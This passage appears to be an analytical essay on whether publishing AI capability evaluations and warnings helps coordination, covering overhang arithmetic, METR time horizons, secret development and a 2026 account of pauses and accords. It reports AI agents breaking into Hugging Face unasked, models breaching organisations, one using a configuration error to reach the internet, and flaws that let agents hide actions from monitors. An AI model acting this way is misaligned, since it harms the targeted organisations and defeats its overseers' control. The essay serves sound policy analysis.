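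Byrnes had made the same distinction in his argument with MadHatter. He strongly supported telling the public what research on making viruses more dangerous involves and why they should care, but strongly opposed enabling millions of people to do it in their garages.

Public warnings were also less likely to draw people into building AI by 2024 than in 2010. In 2010, a talk about superhuman AI could alert a wealthy investor to an opportunity that most people had dismissed. After ChatGPT, investors and governments had little need of MIRI's warnings to see that AI might be powerful. In the small model's terms, *b* had fallen closer to 1 for the same message, while *a* might have risen because more voters and politicians now had a reason to listen. A warning could still backfire if it convinced a government that it had to win the race, so MIRI combined its prediction of disaster with the claim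 that the winner would die too.

But a public that hears only the conclusion has to trust the people who give it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely mostly on general arguments about how AI companies train their systems, and readers who reject those arguments will want to see what actual systems do. Christiano argues for publishing tests of AI capabilities, which would give these readers that evidence.

OpenAI informs the public in another way, by releasing its systems step by step. index.vn's *openai updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that the company's 2026 principles expand this long-standing policy of "iterative deployment". OpenAI argues that society needs to deal with each successive level of AI capability. Like MIRI, it can tell people how powerful AI is becoming without publishing its methods. But it does this by selling a product, and the sales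 help pay for the next system. People also learn only about the systems it chooses to release, which may be weaker than those it already uses internally.

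## Is it worth publishing what AI systems can do?

Independent testers can tell the public things about AI systems that companies leave out, but they have to decide how much to reveal. ARC Evals (now METR) faced this decision in 2023. It tested whether models such as GPT-4 could do dangerous things without human help, and it published few details. Christiano, who headed the organisation it was then part of, argued that it should share much more.

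ARC Evals tested agents, which are language models inside programs that let them work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser. Testers have to build a good agent to find out what a model can do, and in doing so they may find improvements that developers could copy. In *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, ARC Evals acknowledged that publishing its full methods could make harmful capabilities easier to develop.

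Christiano wanted it to publish its tasks, its results and accounts of what agents did well and badly. Most of this is strategic information. He also accepted publishing some technical information about small improvements in agent design, where testers couldn't easily separate it from the results.

### Christiano's case for measurement

Christiano thought most of the risk over the next few years came from AI taking people by surprise. A company that underestimates its model won't guard it properly, because the right level of security depends on what a thief could do with it. Even a cautious company may rely on a safety test without realising the model can tell it is being tested. Governments respond mainly to what AI can visibly do, and clear evidence makes reckless policies harder to defend. He guessed a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

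He expected this information to help outsiders more than builders, who already work with the models every day. The most eager builders were also expanding about as fast as the supply of chips and trained researchers allowed, so making more people enthusiastic would have less and less effect. And recent progress had come mainly from making models larger and more efficient, which doesn't require detailed knowledge of what they can do. Leake, by contrast, feared that news of AI's power would mostly inspire people to build it.

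Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times the harm from the acceleration it caused. For example, if better understanding cut the risk by 30%, the acceleration would add back 3 to 6%. Publishing would still be worthwhile if he had overestimated the ratio by a factor of four, but he had no measurements of either the benefits or the harm.

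### A day now for half a day later

Christiano expected little harm partly because slower progress later can partly offset faster progress now. Suppose companies spend billions on larger models but only millions on agents. Small investments in agents will then yield easy improvements. If nobody makes those investments now, companies will find the same improvements later, in a rush, once agents become profitable. This is the overhang AtillaYasar worried about. Making the easy improvements early leaves fewer to make later.

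Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, because researchers would then have systems like the dangerous ones to study and many more people would be working on the problem.

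If each day of speed-up leads to *r* extra days later, and each later day is worth *v* present days, the net effect is *rv* − 1 present days. With Christiano's numbers, this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0.

| Days given back (*r*) | Value of a later day (*v*) | Net effect of a one-day speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 3 | +0.5 |
| 0 | any | −1 |

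The speed-up breaks even when *r* equals 1/*v*, so modest changes to either guess reverse the answer. Even at break-even, the dangerous capability comes half a day sooner, and the trade is fair only if people make good use of the later time.

Christiano thought *v* might be higher for policy. He believed an extra day for policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value to double several more times. But later days are more valuable partly because people will understand AI better by then. If published tests gave them that understanding now, present days would become more valuable too, and *v* would fall.

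*r* also can't be 0.5 for every kind of progress. If everything in AI happened a day sooner, powerful AI would arrive a day sooner, so *r* must average zero across all kinds of progress. Christiano expected it to be above zero for neglected work such as agent design, and well below zero for better and more plentiful chips, where progress now also speeds up progress later. His calculation therefore can't justify accelerating AI in general. He thought humanity would have been safer if it had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, on worse computers, because further progress would then have been harder to make and easier to regulate. By 2023 he thought further acceleration was probably harmful on balance.

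### Do postponed gains come in a rush?

People more often discuss overhang as an objection to pausing AI. If governments banned progress for five years while chips kept improving, companies could use the better chips to train much stronger systems as soon as the ban ended. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts searched for similar bursts in the history of other technologies and answered "No". The nearest cases in the paper's discussion were land speed records, which caught up partially and briefly, and the US navy between the world wars, whose size probably depended more on international tension than on technology.

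This is a reason to choose a lower value of *r*, though not a decisive one. These histories concern technologies that people stopped improving for a time, while Christiano was describing an underfunded area of an industry that kept growing. According to *Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, a limit on computing power can cause rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or fails, and if progress can then return roughly to where it would have been.

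Computing power may meet the second condition, because chip makers improve their products for other customers too. In the discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk*, one writer said the shortage of chips was strong evidence that no sharp jump would follow a pause. A reader replied that if each of three new generations of chips was four times as good as the last, a three-year pause would end with 64 times as much computing power for the same money. This assumes that chip makers keep improving chips at the same rate while their most eager customers aren't allowed to use them fully.

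The unused potential that Christiano had in mind has probably shrunk. In April 2023, the computing for a large language model's final training run cost around $40 million, a tiny sum for companies worth about a trillion dollars. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the change since then and compares AI with the Web, which spread quickly because offices and homes already had computers and modems. Once an industry has used up the resources that were already available, it has to wait for new ones.

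A chip shortage changes Christiano's calculation in two ways. News about capabilities can't speed up companies that already use every chip they can get, so publishing does less harm. But any speed-up it does cause is more harmful, because few easy gains remain and there is less time left in which later days could become more valuable than present ones. With *r* at 0.2 and *v* at 1.2 (both invented), each day of speed-up causes a net loss of about three quarters of a day.

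### Objections from other researchers

Christiano also thought that better agents could be good in themselves. The agents of 2023 divided a task into steps that people could read, and at each step the model mostly predicted what a person would do. He considered this unusually safe because a company could supervise the steps and reach a given level of ability with a weaker model than it would otherwise need.

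Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that agents would stay like this. He expected companies to train them by reinforcement learning on whole tasks in complex environments, which he considered one of the worst ways to build AI that can be aligned. He also predicted that the models' written reasoning would less faithfully reflect how they reached their answers. Christiano offered to bet that the advantage models get from reasoning step by step and using tools, rather than answering at once, would keep growing.

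Both turned out to be partly right. Models such as o1 do much better when they reason at length, but their developers trained them to do so with reinforcement learning. Christiano had been willing to accept reinforcement learning if an overseer rewarded steps that looked sensible, whatever their results. DeepSeek instead rewarded R1 largely for correct final answers. In *The most important graph in AI right now*, METR's head, Beth Barnes, discussed ten examples of model reasoning that had become ungrammatical and strange. She didn't think the reasoning was strange enough yet for a model to hide long plans to deceive its testers, but she thought it was moving in that direction.

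The claim that agents are a safe route to powerful AI is therefore weaker than it was in 2023. Christiano's case for measurement still holds, because it doesn't depend on how companies train agents. Habryka himself thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall. If reinforcement learning makes agents harder to understand, outsiders need tests more.

Another commenter suggested judging each test by whether somebody else would soon try the same thing. In 2023 a user built ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity. Testing a similar agent under controlled conditions would have added almost no risk, since people were going to build such agents anyway. Testers add risk only when they build something that others would not have tried, or would have tried much later, and they can't always know this in advance. The rule also fails if each large company builds a dangerous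 agent because it expects the others to.

Published scores might also encourage companies to compete for the top place. One reader suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all the models. ARC Evals answered that it had reported only how many agents completed each task, which made it hard to compare one model with another. The organization, since renamed METR, now publishes results for named models. People can learn more about each company's progress this way, but rivals can also see who is ahead.

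In September 2023 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, was about to offer grants for measuring what language models could do. It first asked 47 experienced people in AI safety for their opinion, to guard against the unilateralist's curse: when any one of several actors can release something, the most optimistic one decides. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Eleven had felt torn at first.

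The survey wasn't anonymous, and the officer who chose the respondents wanted to launch the grants and was married to Christiano. It shows that few prominent researchers would have tried to stop the work, but not that the work was good. Soares, one of the four who were unsure, worried that tests would create a false sense of security. He also saw no workable plan for responding once tests revealed a dangerous capability.

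### How people have used METR's measurements

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this doesn't mean the model can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

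METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). A correction in March 2026 reduced recent values by up to 20%. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. For models since 2024, it estimated a doubling time of 109 days with its old tasks and 89 days with its new ones. Changing the tasks therefore raised the estimated growth from about 10 times a year to about 17.

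Forecasters have used these figures to estimate when AGI will arrive. *METR Time Horizons* cited the faster growth as a sign that AGI was perhaps three years away, but predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. Governments also use such measurements. METR works with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and gives technical help to the European AI Office. It accepts free access to models from companies but no payment for assessing their risks.

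AISI makes its own estimates for computer security tasks to help governments prepare, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) drew on technical feedback from an advisory panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the European Union. The report can help governments start from the same facts, but it endorses no particular policy, so they still have to decide how to respond.

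This is much of what Christiano hoped for. People outside the companies can now argue about the speed of progress using numbers instead of impressions, though they have still tended to underestimate that speed. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), concluded from recent test results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

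Even the people who measure AI capabilities have underestimated how fast they are advancing. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 AISI shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

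These errors could mean that publishing measurements improves public understanding less than Christiano expected, or that forecasts would have been even worse without the measurements. AISI's changes favour the second reading, since AISI had an estimate and could correct it within months. A government relying on general impressions might not have noticed that it was wrong.

Tests also have limits that publication can't remove. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a capability evaluation can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. Completing a dangerous task shows that the model is capable of it, but if the model fails, a better agent or a more patient tester might still succeed. The paper also argues that tests of existing models can't reliably predict what future models will do. A published result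 is therefore better evidence that a system is dangerous than that it is safe, and a company overstates the evidence if it presents a model's failure on a test as reassurance.

The test tasks can also become too short to measure the most capable systems. By May 2026, METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, and it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Longer tasks cost more to write and to test on people, so measuring becomes harder just as the results become more important.

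### Releasing AI gradually

OpenAI makes a related argument for releasing its systems step by step. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to see what AI can do, adapt the economy and write regulations. Like Christiano, he preferred a series of small surprises to one large one. But releasing a system, unlike publishing a test result, also lets people use it.

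Altman acknowledged that deployment might one day do more harm than good, by helping malicious people, disrupting society or "accelerating an unsafe race". He wrote that OpenAI would then change its plans significantly. He had shown a draft to Soares, whose remarks appear in *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*. Soares thought Altman had reworded some sentences to allow for other people's views but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his own.

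One problem with Altman's promise is that the company decides when the balance has shifted, and it loses money if it stops releasing systems. Another is that releases can speed up the progress they are supposed to make gradual. ChatGPT's release did this by prompting other companies to spend far more.

Small steps give people time to adapt only if they don't come too quickly. Suppose a law takes two years to write and pass. If time horizons double every seven months, those of the systems it covers will be about 11 times as long when it takes effect. If they double every 89 days, they will be nearly 300 times as long. The European Union needed more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law.

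### Building AGI in secret

Gradual release informs the public only if companies release their best systems reasonably soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that they probably won't once the systems become good enough to do AI research. He guessed that companies already had new capabilities for about three to nine months before announcing them. A company with AGI could keep it secret for longer and use it to build a stronger system. Its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down.

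The faster AI improves, the more capability such a delay hides from the public. If time horizons double every seven months, a system that a company has kept secret for nine months has about two and a half times the horizon of the best system the public knows about. If they double every 89 days, it has more than eight times the horizon.

Kokotajlo expected that a few dozen people would have to judge whether the AI was safe, and that a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Some failures are easy to find because the AI doesn't hide them, but an AI with the wrong goals might try to hide them. If a small, hurried group missed even one hidden failure, the result could be catastrophic. If the group succeeded in controlling the AI, its members would have enormous power over everyone else.

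Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he expected it to intensify the race. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out what American companies were doing even if the American public didn't. There is a precedent in the Manhattan Project, which was less successful at hiding its work from Stalin than from Congress.

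Kokotajlo wanted AI companies to keep their models and code private but report their best internal test scores once their systems passed agreed levels of capability. He wanted them to let at least ten thousand outside researchers study, under close monitoring, every model they used internally. Companies would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why they believed they weren't endangering the public, and let employees criticise it openly. Kokotajlo conceded that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, but he expected 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into checking whether the systems were safe.

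In the discussion of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one reader objected that American companies don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. The reader argued that publishing test scores and giving outsiders access could show competitors which research to pursue, help them raise money and let them train their own models on the answers from the leading company's models. The leading company would then have less time for safety work before a competitor caught up. Someone replied that industry insiders and investors mostly know what is happening already, but that without a credible source the public can dismiss it as hype.

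The disagreement depends partly on whether a company would listen to outside researchers, as an example with invented numbers shows. A company with 50 safety researchers and a six-month lead has 300 researcher-months to check its AI. Suppose disclosure shortens the lead to four months but brings in 500 outsiders who each spend a quarter of their time on the problem. The staff and outsiders together then have 700 researcher-months, more than double the original effort. But if the company ignores the outsiders, its own staff have only 200, and it would have been safer to say nothing. Kokotajlo admitted that the same small group would still make the decisions, though with more people taking part in the argument.

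The same reader pointed out that transparency might hurt careful companies most. Companies that spend more on safety may also guard their secrets better, so a disclosure rule would take more from them than from careless rivals whose secrets leak anyway. He thought overall safety spending would probably rise, but put the chance that public pressure would reduce it at between 2% and 20%.

Other readers doubted that anybody could develop AGI in secret. One thought outsiders could guess what a leading company was working on, since everyone knows which problems remain. A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* expected many competing companies to improve their systems at about the same pace, without one making a sudden jump. But outsiders who know roughly what a company is trying to do may not know whether it has succeeded, and Congress could hardly have debated the atomic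 bomb based on physicists' guesses.

### What companies disclosed about AI doing research

By late 2026, companies had begun to announce some of what Kokotajlo expected them to hide. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

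OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. It hoped to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

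These disclosures came after a much shorter delay than Kokotajlo's three to nine months. Anthropic, for example, published its August figure in September. But the companies measured themselves, chose what to measure and could stop whenever they liked. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led. Its reasons for publishing could also bias the result in either direction, since it could use a high figure to impress investors or a low one to reassure regulators.

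The figures also describe shares of work, which readers can easily mistake for gains in speed. If writing code took up 30% of a research project and AI made it instantaneous, the project would finish only about 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70% of the time goes on running experiments, waiting for chips and deciding what to try next.

Independent evidence is scarce. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human scientists had already studied but not yet published. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original scientists rejected both results. Two cases can't show how much AI speeds up research inside a company with better tools and its own unreleased models. Outsiders could measure that only if the company let them see how long its projects take with and without AI, and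 its competitors would also learn a good deal from that data about how to organise their own research.

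## Has openness about AI danger led to coordination so far?

The companies' reports on automated research added to a series of public statements about AI danger that began in 2023. The years since then are a rough test of whether openness leads to coordination. The test is flawed because AI systems kept improving, which might have alarmed people even without warnings. But we can still trace what people learned, who acted on it and whether the result was binding.

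### Letters and summits

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading lab stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed, started his own AI company that year.

The heads of the leading companies signed the statement on extinction risk two months later, and then governments began to act.

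| Date | Step | Did it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies promised the White House that they would test their systems before release | No |
| October 2023 | President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests | Yes, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| November 2023 | At Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union declared that AI could cause catastrophic harm | No |
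| May 2024 | In Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves | No |

The Bletchley declaration created common knowledge among governments. The United States and China both signed it, so each knew that the other officially accepted the danger. The declaration required nothing of them, but the summit led to useful institutions. Britain set up the body that became AISI, and the participants commissioned the scientific report that Bengio leads.

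In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including leading AI scientists, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, though in 2023 they had signed a statement that described the danger without committing them to any specific action.

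In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023. He thinks researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Christiano similarly expected later days to be worth more than earlier ones. But the argument applies mainly to technical research. Governments could have used the time to write laws, train inspectors and negotiate, none of which requires a powerful model.

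### A promise that came to depend on rivals

From September 2023, Anthropic had a public policy of pausing development if its safeguards weren't good enough for its models. It dropped that promise in a new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy still required Anthropic to delay when it was clearly ahead.

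This is close to the 2013 race model, in which the leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic's original promise could have reassured rivals that it would stop regardless of what they did. Under the new promise, Anthropic will keep going if rivals are close behind, so they have less reason to hold back.

The promise had lasted less than two and a half years. In the small model, sharing knowledge delayed the danger only when agreements lasted at least eight and a half years. One company's policy should be easier to abandon than a treaty, but no AI company has yet spent that long keeping a promise that required sacrifice.

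### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, published independent ones. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

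The victim disclosed the attack first, so OpenAI may have had little chance to keep it quiet. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, so the public learned of some incidents months late. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

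Not everyone received an accurate account. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* attributed the incident to an agent in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face, when in fact one company's agents had attacked another company.

Both developers slowed some of their work in August. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had stopped outside testing of its models' hacking abilities and had suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

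### Competitors agree in public

Many people inside the companies wanted more than temporary pauses. In the letter "Pacing the Frontier", 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi endorsed the request and took the number of signatures as proof that many employees expected a sudden acceleration and were terrified of it.

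The letter worked like the loudspeaker in the merchant experiment. An employee who had worried alone could now see that more than a thousand others shared the worry, and so could every manager and rival company. People could also support the letter's request without agreeing on how soon the danger will come, since those who expect a long wait can still want the tools to be ready.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei linked to the letter and wrote that two things had convinced him that companies must slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he thought could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire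 internet.

Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the access an employee has, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first of these, which it could do alone. Amodei noted that competing companies would need government support for some agreements about pace, because these raise legal problems.

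Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes the first replies to Dario Amodei's proposal. Sam Altman agreed that companies need to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's position but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

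Altman's reply is the clearest case of a public offer leading to a matching one. But Amodei had offered to let outsiders check safety work, not to limit speed, so rivals had no speed limit to match. Musk's version could leave outsiders worse off, because companies would hide more of their best systems, as Kokotajlo feared.

On 21 September OpenAI also asked for shared measurements and common rules for reporting incidents, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It wanted better ways to monitor the acceleration of AI development while trying to bring that acceleration about. The same document lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals.

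### Pauses that outsiders couldn't follow

On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

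Outsiders had learned of OpenAI's pause by 25 September, but OpenAI didn't announce that it had resumed training until 23 October, 22 days after it had done so. Until then, outsiders could have believed that training was still paused. A rival that stopped out of solidarity and waited for the announcement would have lost those 22 days. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms hold back partly because each learns quickly what the other is doing, and OpenAI's delay shows that companies are far from meeting that condition.

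METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes by 22 October. The Straits Times reported the groups' findings alongside OpenAI's more reassuring announcement. Without those findings, the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

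*Coordinated Pausing* had earlier proposed a stricter arrangement, in which testers check models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the related research, and the other developers receive a warning and pause similar work. Developers then study the capability and add safeguards, and nobody resumes until the safeguards meet agreed thresholds. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work and improved their security, but OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and no company announced that it was pausing because a rival had.

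At the end of November, Anthropic did more than repair its security. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models, though it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month.

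A delay at one company postpones a dangerous capability only until a rival reaches it. Suppose the leader would get there in 12 months and its nearest rival in 13. If the leader waits six weeks, the rival gets there first, and the capability appears only one month later than it would have. If the two companies were level, the wait wouldn't delay it at all. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but such small gaps also limit how long one company can postpone a capability by waiting.

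Anthropic also began to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow longer. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company built a new generation every six months and the wait added to that time, 14 days would make each generation take about 8% longer, and 60 to 90 days would make it take a third to a half longer. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

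Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an openly hostile article about Amodei's proposals. If that is right, one of the three leading American developers continued at full speed while another waited. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had lost some of its competitive position by pausing in September and didn't know whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

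### Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, after Trump had met Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits. The two countries would also set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China confirmed both a day later but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump had recently started calling all AI "super intelligence" because he disliked the usual name.

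The White House said the United States and China would hold the next exchange in their AI dialogue by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned to advance the dialogue during Trump's trip to Shenzhen that month. He wanted the two countries to avoid misunderstandings and share good ways of testing advanced models.

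Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed during the trip that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. Without one, the two sides could remember the terms differently. It is also unclear whether the Shenzhen talks counted as the promised exchange.

The two governments had also agreed on similar points before the Hugging Face attack. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The incident channel is newer. It suits a danger that neither government wants, because each would rather hear that the other's agents had escaped than mistake the result for a deliberate attack. It doesn't require either country to slow down, and Trump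 has said that the United States opposes any international regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology.

### An accord without penalties

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight.

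Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it carries no penalties and that no government agency supervises it. It doesn't name the auditors or specify exactly what they must test. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The signatories promised to make their systems safer but accepted no limit on how fast they build them.

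The accord could still count as coordination if the companies keep to it, and it now has some deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting in December, the White House said the companies would have an internal team and an outside auditor in place by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they would adopt minimum standards for their internal controls, and they would aim to have a board committee review their compliance. With these deadlines, outsiders can notice if a company hires no auditor, but not if it hires a lenient one.

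When the companies signed the accord, the administration was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. He wanted it to keep America leading the world in the technology.

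### What caused the response?

The timing suggests that disclosure contributed to coordination. Almost three and a half years passed between the 2023 letter and OpenAI's August pause. Amodei called for slower progress within 17 days of the 26 August reports. Within another 17 days, the United States and China had agreed to talk, and the six companies had signed the accord.

But OpenAI's own pauses are weak evidence that openness works, because a company whose agents have broken into another company has reason to improve its security even if the public never finds out. Stronger evidence comes from people who learned about the attack because somebody published it. Amodei cited METR's report and urged every AI company to act as if the attack had happened to it, which he couldn't have done if OpenAI had kept the attack secret. Even this evidence is mixed, because his own company, Anthropic, had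 found similar incidents itself.

The improvement in AI may have mattered more than any report about it. Amodei put the acceleration first among his reasons, and he could see it inside his own company. Some of the response also began before July, so the attack probably sped up a change that had already started. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described how slowly political institutions respond to AI and argued for government power to intervene when dangerous systems are deployed. That month, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release.

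The effect of legal exposure is harder to separate from the effect of disclosure, since regulators read the same reports as everyone else. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) links tougher enforcement to the recent breaches. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating several AI companies, and the Super Intelligence Force was considering how to apply existing liability law to them. But Axios reported in September that the FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. So companies already had a legal reason to look careful, and the accord let them do so publicly.

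They had commercial reasons too. A rule that slows every company protects whoever is ahead, and large companies can afford lawyers and auditors that a new competitor can't. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made this objection to Amodei's proposals. The FTC's chairman had also warned against companies using safety to keep out competitors. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei announced the delay, and rose 5% on the day of the announcement, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. One day's trading can't show what investors thought of the delay, but the rise gives no sign that they punished Anthropic for it.

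Self-interest doesn't explain everything, because a company that only wanted to keep rivals out could have asked for regulation without delaying its own model. But outsiders can't tell how much the delay set Anthropic back, because only Anthropic knows whether it could otherwise have started training in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that a company at the front speeds up the whole field, though he thinks it can also pull others more strongly towards better practices from there.

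thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the company's own standards fall far short of what is needed.

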